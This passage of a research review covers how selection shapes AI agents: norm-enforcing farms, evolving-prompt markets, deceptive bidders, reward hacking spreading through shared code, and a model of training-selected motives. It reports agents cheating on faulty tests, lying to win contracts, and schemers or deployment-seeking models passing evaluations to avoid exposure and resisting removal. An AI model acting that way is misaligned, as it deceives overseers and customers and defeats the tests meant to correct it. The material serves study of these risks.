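| Beer sent to people | Selfish share at which norm enforcers start to lose | Norm enforcers' long-run share, 10 farms | Long-run share, 100 farms |
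|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% | 47.7% | 27% |
| 10% | 47.4% | 27.9% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 0.2% | Practically zero |

In the last column, with 100 farms and half the beer shared, about 270 quadrillion selfish newcomers would have to appear, one at a time, before one took over. If changes really were that rare, no actual market would last long enough for this to happen. In a large population, the more realistic danger is that many farms lose the rule at about the same time.

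### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Chassang's *pragmatic* norm enforcers avoid the losing position by changing their behaviour with their numbers. In one numerical version:

- below half of the population, they trade with everyone and share nothing;
- from 50 to 85 percent, they trade only with each other but still share nothing;
- from 85 to 95 percent, they share a growing part of their beer, and above that they share half.

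A precedent comes from work on human punishment. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles in which group members punish cheats collectively.

A pragmatic farm never invests less than a selfish one, whatever the mix of the population. Chassang proves that with two types and very rare changes, the population then consists entirely of pragmatic farms at least half the time. The proof requires that exclusion begin only once pragmatic farms make up at least half of the population, and that sharing not begin too early either (for a half share, not before two-thirds). With ten farms and the thresholds above, the population is entirely pragmatic about 99 percent of the time. A lone pragmatic farm at first behaves exactly as its selfish neighbours do, so it can spread by luck. It takes over the population about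 14 percent of the time, compared with 0.005 percent for a plain norm enforcer.

People pay for this resilience. They get no beer at all until pragmatic farms hold 85 percent of the land.

### What happened when language models ran the farms

Chassang also had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, run 100 farms for 100 rounds. Each farm's only memory was a written constitution of at most ten principles, so notes about which seeds grew best took up space that could have gone to commitments to people. Each round, after the farms traded and divided their beer, each farm had a 25 percent chance that the model would rewrite one randomly chosen principle from scratch, using only that round's events. The model then revised every constitution, with instructions to keep what was there and add new observations. At the end of the round, 40 farms died and new ones replaced them.

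All farms in a run started with the same constitution. Farms with the altruist constitution were told to return at least half of their beer to people and to avoid rotten seeds. The enforcer constitution added a rule against trading with anyone not committed to returning at least 40 percent. The norm enforcer constitution also ruled out partners that didn't require their own partners to be selective, "including a rule like this one".

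The pragmatic constitution departed from the theory because real agents could hardly know the exact mix of the population. A pragmatic farm returned half its beer if its trading partner was committed to sharing, and 30 percent otherwise. It also learned what share of all beer had gone to people in the previous round. If that share was above 40 percent, the farm applied every trading restriction. If it was below, the farm asked only that a partner return something.

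The results are averages over ten runs for each constitution, with beer added up over all 100 rounds.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Beer brewed | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

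Alignment declined under all four constitutions. Over the last 20 rounds, farms that started with any of the first three sent people only about 6 percent of their beer. The pragmatic farms stayed ahead of both kinds of unconditional enforcer throughout, but their share also fell. The ranking measures how slowly sharing disappeared, and none of the runs is evidence that sharing can last.

Norm enforcers sent people a larger share of the beer than simple enforcers did, but hardly any more beer in total, because they refused so many trades that there was less to share. Pragmatic farms refused about as many trades and still sent a quarter more beer. Chassang reports a p-value of about 5 percent for that difference.

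Few farms turned completely selfish. Their commitments to people became weaker or conditional, or were replaced by notes about growth and seeds. The refusals lasted longer than the sharing, and farms were still rejecting a good many trades at the end, after most of the benefit to people had gone. This is an uncomfortable reminder of Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can sustain cooperation or "anything else".

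The wording of the constitutions allowed some of this. A farm that promised 40 percent passed the enforcers' test but could invest 60 percent of its beer, while a farm that kept the original rule invested 50 percent. Once the average fell below 40 percent, a pragmatic farm would accept a partner that returned only 10 percent.

It is also unclear why the pragmatic constitution was better. It relaxed restrictions in bad times, as the theory recommends, but it also added a commitment to return 30 percent and gave farms information about how much others were sharing. Testing a version with the commitment and the information but without the relaxed restrictions would have helped to separate these effects.

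Chassang repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, again with ten runs each, and the four ranked in the same order. The pragmatic farms also came first in single runs with GPT-5-mini. In one of its two versions, however, norm enforcers did slightly worse than simple enforcers, with 26.0 percent against 28.5 percent.

### How often the rules change

Chassang chose the high rates of death and rewriting to save computing costs, and they strongly affect the result. Three of the norm enforcer's principles concern sharing or trade. If any of ten slots could be the one rewritten, each farm has a 7.5 percent chance per round of losing one of the three, even before the general revision.

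A rough calculation illustrates the effect in a very large population with the same turnover, where norm enforcers share half and any farm that loses the rule becomes fully selfish. If 2.5 percent of farms lose the rule each round, exclusion removes the selfish ones fast enough to keep about 93 percent of farms enforcing it. If 7.5 percent lose it, the enforcers' share falls below the two-thirds tipping point in nine rounds, and they then disappear. The threshold between these outcomes is a loss rate of about 4.3 percent per round.

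Pragmatic farms with the theoretical thresholds would survive the higher rate and make up roughly 74 percent of the population. But they don't start sharing until they reach 85 percent, so people would get nothing. The 30 percent fallback in the simulated constitution guards against this, though it reduces growth somewhat.

In the models, selfish farms also recover the rule as often as enforcers lose it. Chassang calls this assumption optimistic, since there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. For deployed agents, protecting a rule's text from edits may help the rule survive as much as designing it well. In the simulation, the rule shared a notepad with the seed yields, but a developer could keep it in a file that the agent can read but not edit.

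### Visible rules and necessary partners

Exclusion works only if agents can recognise rule-breakers. Earlier models of evolving preferences also depended on this. In the farming game, a farm could display the norm enforcer's constitution but secretly keep all its beer. If nobody notices, it invests twice as much as an honest farm and spreads as fast as a selfish farm among altruists. If partners catch it and refuse to trade in a fraction d of its meetings, it invests 1 − d, while honest farms invest 1 − s, where s is the share of output the rule takes. The cheat therefore loses ground only if d is greater than s. Partners need to recognise cheats more than half of the time if the rule takes half of an agent's output, but only slightly more than 1 percent of the time if it takes 1 percent.

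A published constitution is only weak evidence of how a model behaves, and Chassang notes that checking all of the model's choices against it might expose a company's trade secrets. Agents could instead judge each other by observed choices. But in the game, a farm has to decide whether to trade before it sees what its partner does with the beer, so it would need a record of the partner's earlier rounds. That record would work like Kandori's labels, and cheats could escape it by changing their names.

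Chassang also suggests training agents to recognise bad behaviour in others, keep evidence of it and report it, because no central monitor can watch every deal. But Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple reporting systems by filing false reports against competitors. Systems that tracked each agent's reliability over time and punished repeated abuse more heavily were harder to exploit.

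A boycott also works only against agents that need partners. In the game, no farm can brew beer alone. Suppose instead that a boycotted selfish farm could still produce a fraction a of its usual output. It would invest a, and if a is greater than 1 − s it would outgrow the enforcers despite the boycott. If the enforcers share half, a boycott fails against any agent that can produce more than half its usual output alone. Chassang accepts that this kind of discipline can't succeed if production becomes heavily concentrated and integrated. A few companies supplying most of the language models would not by itself prevent boycotts from working, since many separate agents with different principles can run on the same model. A boycott can work against the purchasing agent, which has to buy its chairs from others, but it may not work against an agent that writes and runs its own software.

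### Is a suspended rule still the same rule?

Pragmatic enforcement does best in both the theory and the simulation, but it preserves the rule by applying it only some of the time. Chassang argues that a principle can still be meaningful when its application depends on survival, and that this may preserve it better than followers who comply unconditionally and die out. On this view, the rule was always "share when enough others do", so the farm never breaks it.

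This is partly right, but the conditional rule requires much less. Norm-following means keeping to a rule even when an agent would benefit from breaking it, whereas the theoretical pragmatic farm shares only when the boycott of selfish farms at least makes up for what it loses by sharing. That is uncomfortably close to Hendrycks's agent instructed not to get caught breaking the law. The two differ once pragmatic farms are in a large majority, because the pragmatic rule then forbids a farm from secretly keeping its beer even though it would gain by doing so.

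Below half of the population, a pragmatic farm behaves the same as a selfish one, or as one that would start sharing only at 99 percent. All three trade with everyone and share nothing, so others can tell them apart only by their constitutions. The pragmatic rule therefore depends even more heavily on constitutions that others can read and believe.

How much a suspension matters also depends on which rule is suspended. People who miss some beer this year can receive more next year, provided they don't need it to survive. But if a purchasing agent lies to suppliers while honest agents are in the minority, its later honesty doesn't make up for the harm it has already done to them.

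## Experiments that let language-model agents evolve

Chassang's farms started with rules that a person had designed to last. In other experiments, researchers started with ordinary instructions and watched how they changed under competition. These experiments can show which traits spread under a given rule of payment or survival, but only if researchers can separate the effects of selection from those of the writing habits of the model that produces each new generation.

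### A market that made its agents worse at sums

Pilgrim and colleagues gave every agent in their simulated market a starting balance of 1,000 units, plus 100 for each answer, right or wrong. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking switched off. Each round, they had to solve one arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, there was no fine for wrong answers, but every token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit. Each market ran ten times, for 25 rounds.

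The two rules were about equally harsh at first. The average agent lost 215 units a round in the market with fines and 209 in the market with a token charge. To break even, an agent had to get 80 percent of its sums right in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens in the second.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% and 94% | 312 and 443 |
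| Tokens charged | 37% and 10% | 309 and 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% and 67% | 310 and 383 |

The prompts that survived under the fines contained lines like "Double-check your calculations", while those that survived under the token charge contained lines like "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, the whole final population descended from one of the twenty founders. Even then, the average agent was losing about 60 units a round, so the population had probably not finished adapting.

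Accuracy fell in the second market, even though it had no price there, because accuracy and length are *correlated traits*. They vary together across a population, so selection on one also changes the other. With extended thinking off, the model does its working in the text it writes, so an agent that writes less usually calculates less. The correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. Selection did not create this correlation, which was almost as strong in the neutral control, at 0.78.

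The link between short answers and wrong ones comes from the model itself, so it appears in every lineage. By contrast, if a prompt happens to contain both a good buying method and the words "never bluff", rewording can separate the two. No agent decided to cut corners, since none knew the payment rule. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a parallel from training, in which models fine-tuned to win an audience's approval also became more harmful.

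Restraint could disappear in the same way. Suppose a purchasing agent needs a few hundred tokens to check whether a document is confidential before sharing it. A charge for tokens would favour agents that skip the check, even if every customer would gladly pay for it. Nobody has run that experiment. Customers would soon notice a calculator that is wrong nine times in ten, so the result is most relevant to work that buyers pay for without checking.

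### Why the experiment needed a neutral control

Accuracy rose by 29 points even in the neutral control, where agents were replaced and copied at random. This rise is not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it is about half the 57-point gain in the market that fined errors. A language model asked to vary a prompt may tend to add instructions, some of which help with arithmetic.

Pilgrim and colleagues compared both markets with the control and attribute three of the four changes to selection: accuracy rose under fines, and both accuracy and length fell under the token charge. Length also rose under fines, but the result was too close to the control to attribute to selection. The collapse in accuracy under the token charge is the most secure finding, because any bias in the rewording seems to have raised accuracy.

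An early study of cooperation lacked this check. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve agents played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so a donor could not expect direct repayment, but it could see how the recipient had treated its last partner and some of the history before that. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

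Donations grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shrank with GPT-4o and changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash. But cooperation grew in only three of Claude's five runs, those in which the first generation gave away at least 50 percent on average. It failed in the other two, where the first generation gave 44 and 47 percent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that initial donations must reach a threshold for cooperation to grow, though five runs are too few to establish this.

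In another version of the experiment, donors could spend resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude's agents did better with this option, though they used it in only 0.06 percent of encounters. Gemini's agents used it in 14 percent and ended up poorer. This fits the earlier argument that punishers lose little when they seldom have to punish.

Vallinder and Hughes admit that they cannot rule out biased mutation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less so. Donations might therefore have risen or fallen even if a random half of the agents had survived. Selection may also have contributed, since it favoured more generous agents in six generations of Claude's best run, against two in GPT-4o's. A control with random survivors would have shown how much selection contributed.

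These agents were also told to end with as many units as possible and that only the best half would continue. Each was in effect trying to maximise its own units, and in some runs the agents found generosity worthwhile for that purpose.

### Newer models and larger groups

One way around the problem is to allow no mutation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four newer models with a method from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). Each model wrote strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma under an aggressive, cooperative or neutral instruction, then turned them into code. In populations of twelve, higher-scoring agents replaced others until one attitude remained. If scores made no difference, each attitude's chance of winning would equal its starting share, so the baseline is known without a control run.

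When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, chance alone would have given aggression 33 percent of runs. It won between 2 and 27 percent, depending on the model and the style of prompt, when agents always made the moves they intended, and between 14 and 40 percent when a tenth of all moves flipped at random. In the harshest condition, moves flipped in the same way and eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, so chance alone would have given aggression 67 percent of runs. It won up to 77 percent, but in nine of the twelve combinations of model and prompt it won less than 67 percent.

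Group size seems to matter more than model generation. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, either "Selfish" or "Collective", and tended to copy the choices of higher-scoring users. Random changes favoured neither attitude, so without selection each would average half of the population. In a game about contributing to a public good, collective agents made up 40 percent of the population when they played in groups of four and 11 percent in groups of 64. The corresponding shares were 56 and 19 percent in a game about a shared resource, and 18 and 9 percent in one about averting a disaster.

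The public goods game doubles each contributed unit and divides it equally among the group, so a contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. Collective agents are also more likely to be grouped only with each other by chance when groups are small. If half the users are collective, a collective agent has a one in eight chance of having only collective partners in a group of four, and almost no chance in a group of 64. The model leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, both of which would slow the copying.

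### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Deception became more frequent in an experiment where no agent was replaced. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder knew its own true abilities, costs and deadlines. The client, another language model, saw only the bidders' claims, which an auditing model compared with the facts. After one session, each agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions.

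GPT-5, whose instructions did not mention deception, won 6 percent of contracts before the rewriting and 48 percent after it. The share of its turns containing a false claim rose from 64 to 78 percent. All six models in the study showed the same pattern, with the share of turns containing a false claim rising by 12 to 20 percentage points.

Before their instructions were rewritten, every model already made at least one false claim about its abilities in 84 percent or more of its sessions, yet none won more than 10 percent of its contracts. So lying alone can't explain the later success. The new instructions may also have made the bids more persuasive in honest ways.

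Ying and colleagues also steered some agents towards honesty. With this steering, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. It deceived in fewer turns, but its sessions averaged more than five distinct false claims, compared with fewer than four after unguided rewriting. Because the steered agent still lied, the comparison gives little evidence of how a bidder that never lied would have done.

The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but its design doesn't support that claim because there was no population for an honest newcomer to enter. One agent revised its own instructions once, which is closer to learning than to population selection. It would become selection if a firm copied the winner's instructions into its other agents. The clients had no memory of earlier contracts, and Ying and colleagues concede that their arena may miss the long-term effects of reputation.

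### Cheating as a copied habit

A habit can also spread without any agent being replaced. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the predictions and analysis for each in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by making its program return the wrong answer.

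In the first experiment, agents working alone cheated in 7 percent of cases. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, and a program marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

This counts as selection among habits. The variants are ways of dealing with a faulty test, and a habit's fitness is the rate at which later agents adopt it. The automatic check selects entirely for cheating, because correct code can never earn the "accepted" mark. Agents inherit the method but not the text, as in the first experiment, where every agent that cheated wrote its own code.

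An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats there also cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected work would help. Deleting it would be closer to culling the variant itself than rejecting it is.

Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents to follow how cheating spreads over longer distances, and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no marks showing whether it had been accepted. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the honest agents planted in a network posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 percent.

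Warnings hurt honest agents much less than boycotts did in the farming game, where refusing a partner meant losing a trade. But warnings have to come early. In one experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning about an unmarked cheat, and 82 percent did so if the cheat had already been accepted into the record.

The habit of cheating carried over poorly to new settings. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents without that experience. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the gap shrank to 39 percent against 32 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. Cheating of this kind spreads fast but may die out unless a shared code repository or memory preserves the record of it.

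Susceptibility also varied by model. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and accepted cheats raised cheating in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating could not spread by copying among agents that behaved this way, even if the check rewarded it.

### What varies, what is inherited and who selects

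| Experiment | What varies | What passes on | Who or what selects | Comparison that isolates the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | A reworded prompt | Bankruptcy and profit | Random removal and random parents |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Written strategies | Survivors' strategies, as advice | Final wealth | None for biased mutation |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Attitudes | The attitude | Game scores | Each attitude's starting share |
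| Willis and colleagues | Models and attitudes | Both choices | Users copying better-paid users | Unbiased random changes |
| Ying and colleagues | One agent's instructions | Its own revision | The agent, after one session | None for rewriting without competition |
| Vaid | Ways of handling a faulty test | A method visible in the record | The automatic check and the agents reading the record | Empty or honest records |

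The selectors in the fourth column are formulas, simulated users or other language models, not real customers, and most respond to a single score. A person deciding whether to renew a contract may weigh price, accuracy and a recent bad experience. As a next step, Pilgrim and colleagues propose markets that price accuracy and tokens together, which would show whether even a small fine for errors prevents the collapse.

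### The contest that nobody has run

No published experiment appears to put satisficing and maximising language-model agents into one population and let the more successful replace the rest. Existing studies mostly vary whose interests the agents serve, while every agent still pursues those interests without limit. In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), agents in a simulated hunter-gatherer society differ in whether they serve themselves, their kin or their group, but all aim to maximise survival and reproduction. Chassang compared agents with different rules, but in separate runs, so the rules never competed directly.

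*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) comes closest to a contest between goal structures. Its agents wrote programs to play games and could read their opponents' earlier code. Some maximised their score, others maximised it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group had instructions to deceive where that helped. The researchers measured how each type scored against the others and put the averages into the replicator equation.

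In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents bound by a rule against exploitation were stable once common, and so were deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense, the plain maximisers took over from every starting mixture and the rule-bound agents disappeared. The population shares were calculated from average scores, and no agent in the experiment actually replaced another. All the agents ran on one model, Kimi-K2.

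Satisficing has been tested separately, but without competition. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave single learning agents a bounded reward, capped at the amount of relief the agent lacked at the start. On several tasks, the agents learned to satisfy the reward signal without doing the work it was meant to represent. A bounded goal can evidently go wrong even without competition.

An older result suggests that experimenters should also check whether agents behave as labelled. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes a study by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 software agents written by computer science students. The agents generally stopped searching on a variable once they reached a satisfactory value. In a shopping problem, agents written by students told to maximise did not differ significantly from agents written by students told to copy their own habits.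 An experimenter who writes "maximise" in one prompt and "settle for enough" in another may get two groups that behave alike.

A proper contest could adapt the market of Pilgrim and colleagues to the chair-buying task. Half of the agents would accept any quote of $90 or less, and the other half, the maximisers, would look for the lowest total cost. The experimenters would vary the cost of a quote, which affects how far the agents with a fixed limit fall behind. They would also need a neutral run without selection, because a model that rewords prompts might drop the $90 limit or change it to "the best price you can find". Maximisers would then spread even if they had no advantage.

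Twenty agents and ten runs would be too few to detect a small difference in fitness. Suppose satisficers have 5 percent lower fitness, start as half of the population, and agents replace one another one at a time. In a population of twenty, satisficers would take over in 37 percent of runs, compared with 50 percent if fitness were equal. The experimenters would need about 120 runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. With 200 agents, satisficers would take over in only about 0.6 percent of runs, and ten runs would usually be enough.

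## Training as selection: which motives are reinforced

Unlike the experiments with evolving prompts, training changes the underlying model, and it can strengthen motives that no prompt mentions. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so it also strengthens whatever produced that behaviour. Any restraint that a developer wants in the finished product must be learned during training or persist through it.

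### How a motive gains influence

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a model's decisions as the combined result of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations that affect what the model does. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. The more the model's actions would change without a pattern, the more influence the pattern has. A motive is a pattern that makes the model favour whichever actions it predicts will lead to a certain result, such as a high score. The term is only an aid to predicting behaviour and does not imply that anything inside the model resembles a wish.

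Their central claim is that a motive gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second model that judges its work. Suppose some of the tests are wrong. An agent that wants to write correct code fails those tests and makes no special effort to raise the judge's score. An agent that wants reward writes code that passes the faulty tests and tailors its work to what the judge scores highly. The second agent gets more reward, so training strengthens its motive more.

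Training can also reinforce a motive because it happens to lead to rewarded behavior. For example, an agent might want a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can raise that number only by passing tests, training reinforces this motive. If it discovers how to edit the log, it no longer needs to pass tests, and the motive loses its advantage. Training can therefore favor this motive in a weak model but not in a more capable one.

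### Three kinds of motive that fit best

*Fitness-seekers* want to gain influence over the model's later behaviour, or want something that leads almost directly to it. The best-known type is the reward-seeker, which wants a high score for its own sake. *Schemers* want something they can get only after training has selected them, such as a world full of paperclips in the distant future. They score well in training as a means to that end. The remaining possibility is a mixture of narrow motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a "kludge". A coding agent might separately want to pass sound tests, pass faulty ones and flatter the judge, in the proportions that earn the most reward.

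Some narrow motives operate only in certain settings. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model studied at Anthropic that cared about cheating on coding tasks but behaved well in chat. A rule, such as never cheating when a particular warning is present, can also be a narrow motive. Norm-following therefore fits the selection model, but training protects a rule only where following it doesn't lower the score.

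In ordinary training, all these motives can produce the same behaviour. They produce different behaviour in what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer a high reward for doing something harmful or useless.

| Motive | Ordinary training | Honest test | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Does whatever scores best | Takes the reward | Probably acts as if a grader were still scoring it |
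| Seeker of influence after release | The same | Refuses, to avoid exposure | Tries to stay in use |
| Schemer | The same | Refuses, to avoid exposure | Seeks long-term power |
| Mixture of narrow motives | The same | Depends on the mixture | Often much the same as in training |
| The motive the developer intended | Scores lower where grading is flawed | Refuses | Does what the developer wanted |

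Schemers may be slightly less fit than the table suggests. A schemer may want to copy itself to another computer, or may mistake a trap for a real chance to seize power, and either could lead people to stop using it. Mixtures are weaker on unfamiliar tasks because no narrow motive covers such tasks, whereas a reward-seeker can still work out what the grader wants. Mixtures can do just as well as the others if training uses only a handful of reward schemes, because one motive for each scheme is then enough.

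### Why intended motives can survive

Training weakens an intended motive when disobeying the developer earns more reward than obeying. Suppose that 5 percent of training tasks have faulty tests, on which honest code earns nothing and cheating earns full reward. An honest motive then earns 0.95 on average and a reward-seeking one earns 1, so under the replicator equation the ratio of honest to reward-seeking influence is multiplied by 0.95 each round. If the honest motive starts out a million times as influential, the two become equally influential after about 270 rounds. If developers repair most of the tests, leaving one faulty task in a thousand, reaching that point takes about 13,800 rounds, and training may well stop before then.

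The starting ratio in this example represents what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning everything besides selection on behaviour that makes one motive more likely than another. They compare the process to Bayesian updating, in which evidence shifts an initial belief without erasing it. A model learns to imitate human text before reinforcement learning begins, and this still strongly influences its behaviour afterwards. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores how such starting dispositions can become self-reinforcing during training, which it calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

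Training also can't reinforce a cheat that the model never tries. If a model would try a particular cheat once in a million attempts on average, a training run of 100,000 attempts has a 90 percent chance of never including it. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without some of the cheats that their graders would have rewarded, because the models never came across them.

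Other priors favour different motives. A single general aim may take up less of the network than dozens of specialised ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. Many long-term goals would lead to scheming, so training is more likely to produce one of them, although one commenter replied that counting goals proves nothing without an account of how neural networks learn. But schemers have to reason from a distant goal to the current task, a step that reward-seekers can skip. Developers can raise the prior of the motive they intend by describing it to the model clearly and often.

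Developers can also reduce the disadvantage of good motives by repairing the grading or by changing the instructions during training, which is called *inoculation prompting*. If the prompt says that special-casing the tests is acceptable for this exercise, an agent that follows instructions can do so and earn full reward, so training should not weaken its obedience. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks techniques like this can bring aligned motives close to maximum fitness. Inoculation prompting relies on customers never giving the agent the same permission by accident.

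### When developers test the finished model

A developer usually tests a model before releasing it, and retrains or discards one that fails. In a test that rewards honesty, a reward-seeker earns reward by admitting its motives, but the admission may prevent its release. Good tests can favour intended motives even where training rewarded something else.

Schemers and agents that seek influence after release want to be deployed, so they have a reason to pass these tests. Testing may therefore select for hidden motives. Even if a model has no hidden plan, developers who keep adjusting it until it passes may teach it to behave well in tests, or to recognise them. Mallen and Shlegeris believe this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

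The bind exists only if failing a test has consequences. A company that sees a small rise in cheating alongside a large rise in coding ability may release the model anyway. If it does, its tests do little to counter the training reward.

### What the model leaves out

Mallen and Shlegeris list several ways their account could fail. Early lessons may determine later ones, so a model that graders caught cheating a few times might never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. Models may misjudge their own situation, which hurts schemers most because their plans are the longest. AI workers may one day shape their successors' motives in such detail that scores on behaviour hardly matter. If many copies of an agent share a memory, ideas stored there can also spread by a kind of cultural selection, regardless of what training reinforced.

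Another objection, from Oliver Habryka, may be more serious. He argued that the model omits reflection. An advanced AI could examine its own motives and revise them. A purchasing agent might notice that it wants both low prices and honest dealing, conclude that training gave it one of these by accident, and drop it. Selection on past behaviour wouldn't predict which one it would drop. Mallen has since agreed that reflection might be the main cause of AI motives. If so, the behavioural selection model would apply only to systems that don't yet think much about what they want.

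### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when an audience grades a model's output. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning message and the reasoning behind it. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the model to stay truthful throughout.

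The table gives the results of the second method on new products, candidates and articles. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misrepresentation in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Wins against its untrained version | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
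| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, an untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training, the model advertised "soft and flexible silicone", which appears nowhere in the product description. In another example, a trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the source's figure was at least 78.

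False messages became more common in five of the six rows, though they remained rare in most. The abstract reports relative changes, which look larger, and pairs figures from different runs. It sets a 6.3 percent gain in sales beside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but in the run with that gain, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 percent of pitches. The 6.3 percent is a margin over an even split in head-to-head choices, not a measure of sales.

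It is also unclear how much the extra falsehood helped the models win. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches barely improved, winning 50.08 percent of the time, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, the largest relative increase in the sales task. Training may instead have reinforced falsehood because it accompanied some other feature of the winning pitches, such as vivid detail, which is the kind of effect *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracks. A run trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from training on the model's own writing, as the neutral control did in the arithmetic market.

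El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches from Llama before and after training. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, so the persuasive gains carried over to human readers. But the participants saw only the pitches and never bought or returned a product, so this part of the experiment can't show whether customers would have punished the false claims later.

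Whether training penalises a satisficer depends on how outputs are graded. Mallen and Shlegeris note that motives can vary in how strongly they drive a result, and some may only tend to produce more of it than usual. Pass-or-fail grading would not penalise such a motive, but the audience in El and Zou's study picked the better of two messages, so a good-enough pitch still lost to a slightly better one. Training by comparison puts the same pressure on a satisficer as a market where everyone copies the top earner.

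### Later training and the wish to please the grader

A model can cheat to earn reward without having reward as its goal. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes *reward-hacking*, which is earning reward by unintended means, from *reward-seeking*, which is reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it. In a well-known example, an AI playing a boat-racing game hacked its reward by spinning in circles, though it had no concept of a grader. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example by declining to fake a test result only because a grader would probably notice.

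The second model looks well behaved, so counting its misdeeds won't reveal its motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that changes what models believe about the grader and checks whether their behaviour changes to match. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on about 9,200 invented documents such as memos, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If both copies then write in the style they think the grader likes, the grader's preferences influence them more than the leadership's do.

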